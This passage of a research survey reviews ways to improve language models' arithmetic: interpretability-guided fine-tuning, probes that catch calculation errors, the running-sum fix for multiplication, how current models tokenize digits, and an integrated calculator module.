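| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The two higher-rank versions trained the same number of weights, and ordinary LoRA trained slightly more, so the choice of layers helped. The chosen layers beat random ones by an average of four points here and two points when all the ranks were larger.

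This is the best evidence so far that a circuit can guide training, but it doesn't show that circuit analysis was necessary. The method needs a complete fine-tuning run to find the right layers. An engineer could then check which layers' weights had changed most, and might well choose the same ones. The main comparison leaves out both this option and existing methods that divide LoRA's capacity between layers automatically. It also covers only mathematical tasks, so we don't know whether the method harms other abilities.

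Wang and colleagues reused the analysis for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, choosing the layers by combining the circuits for the separate steps. Accuracy was 65.5 percent, compared with 62.3 percent for random layers and 67.2 percent for layers chosen from the two-step problem's own circuit.

### Locating the mistake in the text

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried to find both the word where a solution goes wrong and the components that could have prevented it. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems made from templates. Their method has three steps:

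1. Generate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and find the token that decides which answer the model will reach. In one example, the text "6 girls were absent, but" led to the right answer if the next word was "the" and to a wrong one if it was "no".
2. Find the attention heads and neurons that favour the right token when their output is doubled.
3. Train only those components to prefer the right token.

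The researchers also ran the method without step 2, so that training could change any component. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, alongside ordinary LoRA training on the same set of problems:

| Model | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

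Finding the decisive token improved accuracy much more than selecting components, which made almost no difference. The gains were smaller in all four models when the researchers instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed. Finding the decisive token requires only running the model from different points in its own solution and checking the answers, so most of the benefit came from an automated form of ordinary error analysis.

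Selecting components might still limit the damage to other abilities. In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B using the cruder way of finding the token, the score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell by 4.0 points without selection and by 0.4 with it. But under the better method, no general test score changed by more than two points, with or without selection. The study also has little to do with addition, because Prakash and colleagues found that most of the models' errors were in logic, not arithmetic.

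*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) reports a simpler intervention, which is to find the weights that matter for mathematics in particular and scale them. This raised GSM8K scores by three to six points in four small models. The method doesn't require knowing what the weights calculate, only which ones matter.

### Why a model gets stuck on the middle digits

The largest gain came from a study of multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed. After ordinary training, the models got fewer than 1 percent of the products right, although about 81 percent of the individual digits were correct. A 12-layer model did no better.

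The same small network reached 100 percent accuracy when trained with implicit chain of thought, an earlier method in which the training examples at first include all the written steps of the calculation. After each pass through the data, the trainers remove a few more steps, until only the question and the answer remain. Bai and colleagues compared the two models to find out what the failing one lacked.

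The comparison centred on a quantity they call the running sum. Count columns from the right, starting at 0. Let sₖ be the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, and let rₖ₋₁ be the carry from the previous column. Then

running sum tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, digit = tₖ mod 10, and carry rₖ = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down.

For 47 × 86 = 4042, this gives:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
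|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The running sum contains everything the model needs for the current digit and the next carry. With four-digit numbers, column 3 has four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. To write that one digit, the model therefore has to combine ten products of digits from across both numbers, which the researchers call a long-range dependency.

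They found that the failing model hadn't learned these dependencies. When they changed one digit of the question at a time, the model's scores for the middle digits of the answer often didn't change as they should have. Probes also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model. In that model, each attention head in the first layer focuses on a pair of digits and stores information about their product at various positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for the current digit. The successful model also represented digits with periodic features, as pretrained models do.

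The failing model quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the first digit and the hundreds digit.

Bai and colleagues then added a second goal to ordinary training. At each digit of the answer, a simple linear readout from two attention heads in the second layer had to predict the running sum, and its average squared error counted towards the loss:

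total loss = ordinary loss + λ × error in the running sum,

where λ sets the weight of the new goal. Accuracy rose from under 1 percent to 99 percent, with no written steps in the training data.

The change has a clear stated motive and follows closely from the diagnosis, but ordinary error analysis could probably have led to it too. The digit-by-digit errors show that the model gets stuck on the middle digits of the answer, which depend on the most products. The running sum is part of the schoolbook method, and training models on intermediate results was already common practice. The internal analysis added evidence that a successful model represents the running sum, and it identified a good place to attach the readout. The study doesn't test whether another intermediate quantity, such as the carry alone, would have worked as well.

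Other methods had also solved the problem without the extra goal. Implicit chain of thought had already reached 100 percent. Two years earlier, Shen and colleagues' small models had matched this on five-digit numbers, with padding, reversed products and 300,000 examples. Bai and colleagues also used fixed-length numbers with reversed digits, so their 12-layer model may have failed because of too little data or its training settings. The failure is real, but it isn't a general limit on what transformers can learn. Bai and colleagues describe their fix as specific to this task and leave a more general one to future work.

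*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that researchers should have started from multiplication and not from the transformer. It claims that the long-range dependency arises only because people write numbers in a single line. If we lay out the products of the digits in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby information, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This shows how far an engineer can get by analysing the task without examining a network's internals, although a model built around such a grid can't replace a language model.

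### Detecting a wrong sum and asking again

Some repairs leave the weights unchanged and try to catch errors as they happen. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations at the equals sign of three-digit sums. On a set of problems half of which the model got wrong, the probes identified the correct first digit more than 90 percent of the time. Other probes predicted with more than 90 percent accuracy whether the model's own first digit would be right.

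The researchers considered whether the probes might be adding the numbers themselves. Probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, but they recovered the answer reliably only from much later layers. If the probes had been adding, they should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available. The researchers concluded that the late activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use.

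The researchers then applied an error detector trained on plain sums to 685 steps from word problems. Whenever it flagged a step, a program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. The detector flagged 178 errors and 22 correct steps. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8 percent) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. With a more forceful message, it corrected fewer errors and got one of the correct steps wrong.

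The detector therefore works much better than the repair. Sun and colleagues don't compare the repair with asking the model to redo every step, and that comparison would show how much the probe contributes. The model also had to write each step as an equation, so a few lines of code could have found and corrected every wrong sum. A probe would be more useful where no such check exists.

The detector also did not depend on knowing how models represent numbers. The researchers tried circular probes like those of Levy and Geva, and these did about as well as standard probes. For the corrections, they chose a small general-purpose neural network, which had performed best. Wen and colleagues had a similar result in Qwen3-4B, where a correction based on the geometry of carries barely outperformed a plain probe.

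### When finding the fault doesn't fix it

All these repairs rely on the assumption that once researchers find where a model makes a decision, they can change it there. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tested this assumption on sign errors, in which the model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong sign.

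The researchers studied five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts (a method from calculus). In every model, most of the wrong signs arose in the last quarter of the network, but the mechanisms differed. Two late layers in Qwen make a minus sign more likely whatever the right answer is, and another layer sometimes counteracts them. A late layer in Llama-3.3-70B strengthens whichever sign the model already favours.

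They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the model's activations when it was about to write the wrong sign. This corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama on integration problems. It corrected between 24 and 70 percent in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, depending on the model and task. It corrected almost none in Phi-4, although the sign emerged just as late and the researchers had located it just as clearly. About 15 layers in Phi-4 contribute to the sign, and together they favour it by a much larger margin than in the other models. Agarwal and colleagues cite a related finding by Hase and colleagues that locating information in a network doesn't predict where editing its weights will work.

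Even in Llama, the intervention isn't yet a usable repair. It pushes the model from minus to plus regardless of which is right, so it also made correct minus signs wrong. It didn't affect correct plus signs in Llama, but in Mistral it damaged correct answers of both kinds. Using it safely would require knowing which minus signs were wrong, and anyone who knew that could correct them in the text.

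## Which of these fixes do deployed models use?

The current models whose tokenizers are known either give each digit its own token or group digits in threes. One family of open models deliberately forms the groups from the right, and Claude may do so too. No general-purpose model is publicly known to use Abacus embeddings, FoNE or BitTokens. Most developers rely instead on written reasoning and code, which make the specialized fixes less necessary but also have drawbacks.

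### How current models split numbers

Anyone can download an open model's tokenizer and check how it splits numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists token counts for numbers on either side of 10 and 100. Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi give each digit its own token, so 10 takes one more token than 9, and 100 takes one more than 99. Llama 3 uses a single token for each of these four numbers. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also have a token for every number of up to three digits.

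The table adds closed models, for which outsiders often have to infer the scheme:

| Models | Digits per token | Counted from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Gemma 3, Mistral, Phi | 1 | – | Published tokenizers |
| Llama 3 | Up to 3 | Left | Published tokenizer |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Up to 3 | Left | Published tokenizer |
| Trinity | Up to 3 | Right | Technical report |
| Gemini 2.5 | Probably 1 | – | Token counts |
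| Claude 3 | Probably up to 3 | Probably right | A copying test |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Probably up to 3 | Unknown | Token counts |

OpenAI's GPT-5 still groups digits from the left, and Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token. Both contradict Buckley's prediction, in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (July 2024), that all future models would group digits from the right.

One reason may be that few developers test the alternatives. Meister observes that they usually pick a tokenizer by its vocabulary size, how well it compresses text and an informal look at the results, and rarely revisit the choice. Developers also have to weigh arithmetic against other goals. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenizers across 31 languages, and 16 of the tokenizers came first for at least one language.

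### Trinity and Claude

Arcee's Trinity is the clearest example of a released model trained with right-to-left chunking. Its largest version has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives only one reason for using this chunking, which is Singh and Strouse's finding about aligned groups. The developers took their first version of the splitting rule from *SuperBPE*. They describe tests of vocabulary size and of SuperBPE's multi-word tokens, but none of digit grouping, so we don't know how much it helped Trinity.

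The evidence for Claude is weaker. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer, and Hugging Face called Claude's right-to-left grouping a rumour. The best direct evidence is Buckley's copying test, in which a Claude 3 model began "1000" with the token 1. In his addition tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also added all 300 pairs of 18- to 20-digit numbers correctly. GPT-4o got 89.7 percent right, or 96.3 percent when the numbers had commas.

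For later Claude models, outsiders have relied on Anthropic's token-counting service. Bie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 uses d/3 tokens, rounded up, for a number with d digits. This shows that the digits are grouped in threes, but not whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, since 12345 takes two tokens whether it is split into 123 and 45 or 12 and 345.

The same problem affects *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's token counts. It groups digits from the right but, according to its documentation, can't establish where the real boundaries lie. Its results do suggest that the groups of three survived a change of tokenizer. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) identified Opus 4.7 as apparently the first Claude model with a new tokenizer. ctok still uses groups of three for that model, and its totals matched Anthropic's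 for all 962,054 texts in its largest test set. It treats Fable 5 as having the same vocabulary.

Such inferences are uncertain, as the findings on Gemini show. Buckley listed Gemini 1.5 Pro as grouping digits in threes from the left, whereas Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash count each digit as one token. Google may have switched methods between versions, or one of the inferences may be wrong.

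### No sign of the newer number embeddings

Closed laboratories don't disclose their positional encodings or input layers, so one of them could be using a specialized number embedding without outsiders knowing. Token counts provide some evidence against this. FoNE (in its main form) and BitTokens give every number a single token, but in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, longer numbers take more tokens. Abacus embeddings wouldn't change the counts, so token counts can't rule them out.

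Open models are easier to judge. Trinity's developers changed the digit grouping to improve arithmetic, but they did not add Abacus embeddings. They used standard rotary positions in some attention layers and no positional encoding in the others.

Kreitner and colleagues say they haven't worked out how to put BitTokens, which store a number as its 64 bits, into a commercial model. A program would have to find every number in ordinary text and handle different notations. The model would also have to choose a suitable precision for its answer, since 5, 5.0 and 5.00 have the same value but aren't always interchangeable. They suggest that separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals might help. They have tested BitTokens only in small models, and a company would have to commit to the design before an expensive training run.

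### How well do frontier models calculate?

Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine tasks. The numbers came from the same range as in their BitTokens experiments, with up to 15 significant digits. The researchers told the models not to use calculators or code, or to write out steps in the answer, though models trained to reason could still reason before answering. They couldn't verify that the closed models followed these instructions, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

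Almost all the models were perfect at sorting numbers, finding the largest or smallest, and placing a number in an interval. Addition and averages were nearly solved too, with or without reasoning. Multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations were much harder. On these, no model with little or no reasoning scored above 60 percent, which corresponds to getting roughly nine of the 15 digits right before the first mistake. Models that reasoned at length did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

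Addition is nearly solved only for numbers of this size. Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Gemma 3 27B on sums of up to 100 digits, and told them to write just the answer. Most of the models made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits, and all became much less accurate as the numbers grew.

Two kinds of mistake explained most of the failures, from 55.6 percent of them for Gemma 3 to 92.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

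- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted by three digits, the length of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models shifted by one.
- **Close carries.** The model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

The specialized fixes address these same two difficulties, lining up digits and carrying. Gemini still has trouble lining up digits, even though it reads them one at a time.

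The close-carry errors also help explain why accuracy falls with length. Bie and colleagues found that they occur roughly independently, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If the model got 1 percent of close carries wrong, 86 percent of such sums would be free of these errors. If it got 5 percent wrong, only 46 percent would be.

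All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Comparable tests of late-2026 models don't seem to be public, and those models may well do better.

### What written reasoning and code replace

A model that reasons in writing can apply several of the fixes itself. It can regroup the digits with commas, or work from the units digit and write down each carry, so developers don't have to change the tokenizer or the positional encoding. Reasoning in writing also helps with other tasks, such as law and programming.

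The large token counts are consistent with long multiplication. Two 15-digit numbers have 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of digits to multiply. If the model uses 20 tokens on each pair, that takes 4,500 tokens before it adds up the results or checks them. The answer itself, rounded to 15 digits, would take about five tokens at three digits per token.

Written reasoning doesn't always help this much. Dutulescu and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which prompting models to think step by step barely improved their arithmetic. The models that did well in Kreitner and colleagues' study had probably benefited from training to reason at length, which a prompt alone doesn't provide.

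Running code is more reliable. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run programs, it usually added the numbers with a few lines of Python and did far better than any model without code, even on long sums. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use code or miscopied the result. Because the model has to read the numbers, write them into the program and copy out the answer, the way it represents digits still matters a little.

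### Are reasoning and tools just crutches?

Kreitner and colleagues say it would still be useful for models to calculate internally. A model that needs thousands of tokens for one calculation soon runs out of room for a problem with many steps. Calling a calculator is exact, but the model has to recognize that it needs one, set up the calculation correctly and wait for the result. The result comes back only as text, so the model can't use it within the same run of the network. A model that calculated internally could use intermediate values while working on something else.

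Dutulescu and colleagues add that more reasoning doesn't give a model a better sense of what a number is. Models have written plausible explanations and still concluded that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Bie and colleagues accept that tools or targeted training could probably fix errors in addition, but they see these errors as one example of a wider problem. Developers can't find and patch every such weakness by hand.

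The objection that a fix uses too many tokens is much stronger against long reasoning than against tools. A short program takes perhaps a few dozen tokens, works for numbers of any length, and gives the exact answer. A new number embedding seems to add little for someone who only occasionally needs to multiply two numbers. The case for one is stronger when a model has to process a table of tens of thousands of numbers, which takes many tokens even if the model never calculates anything, or when it needs many rough calculations that nobody thought to hand to a tool.

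### A calculator inside the network

A third possibility is to put the calculator inside the model. Florian Dietz and Dietrich Klakow did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *IGC*, whose name stands for Integrated Gated Calculator. They left the model's own weights unchanged and added a module with 17 million parameters after an early layer. It works in three steps:

1. **Read the problem.** When the user's message ends, an attention mechanism collects the relevant tokens and predicts each digit of the two numbers, along with the operation.
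2. **Calculate.** The module takes the most likely digits and operation and computes the exact answer with ordinary arithmetic on the graphics processor.
3. **Pass on the result.** A second trained part adds the answer's digits to the activations from which the model writes its reply. Learned gates control how much it adds at each token, and can stay almost closed when the text needs no arithmetic.

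The model then writes the answer directly, with no intermediate steps and no call to an outside program.

Training a network involves tracing how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but this can't be traced through a step that chooses a definite digit. Dietz and Klakow therefore labeled each training problem with its numbers and operation, and trained the reading step separately on those labels.

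The modified model scored 98 to 99 percent on BigBench Arithmetic, which tests the four basic operations on numbers with up to five digits. It did much better on multiplication than PaLM, a model more than 60 times larger, but PaLM was given only examples in its prompt and no special training. A version of Llama with an ordinary add-on module of the same size, trained on the same data, is a fairer comparison. That version did far worse, so most of the improvement came from the calculator.

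This design avoids both the long reasoning and the wait for a tool. Dutulescu and colleagues describe OccamLLM, which similarly connects a model's activations to an exact calculator without further training the language model. But the published version of IGC performs only one calculation per problem, and Dietz and Klakow tested it on short, standardized questions and left word problems for later. It also runs only when the user's message ends, so it can't help with sums that come up during the model's own reasoning. On long problems, that is where the model would need it most. No released general-purpose model is known to contain such a module.
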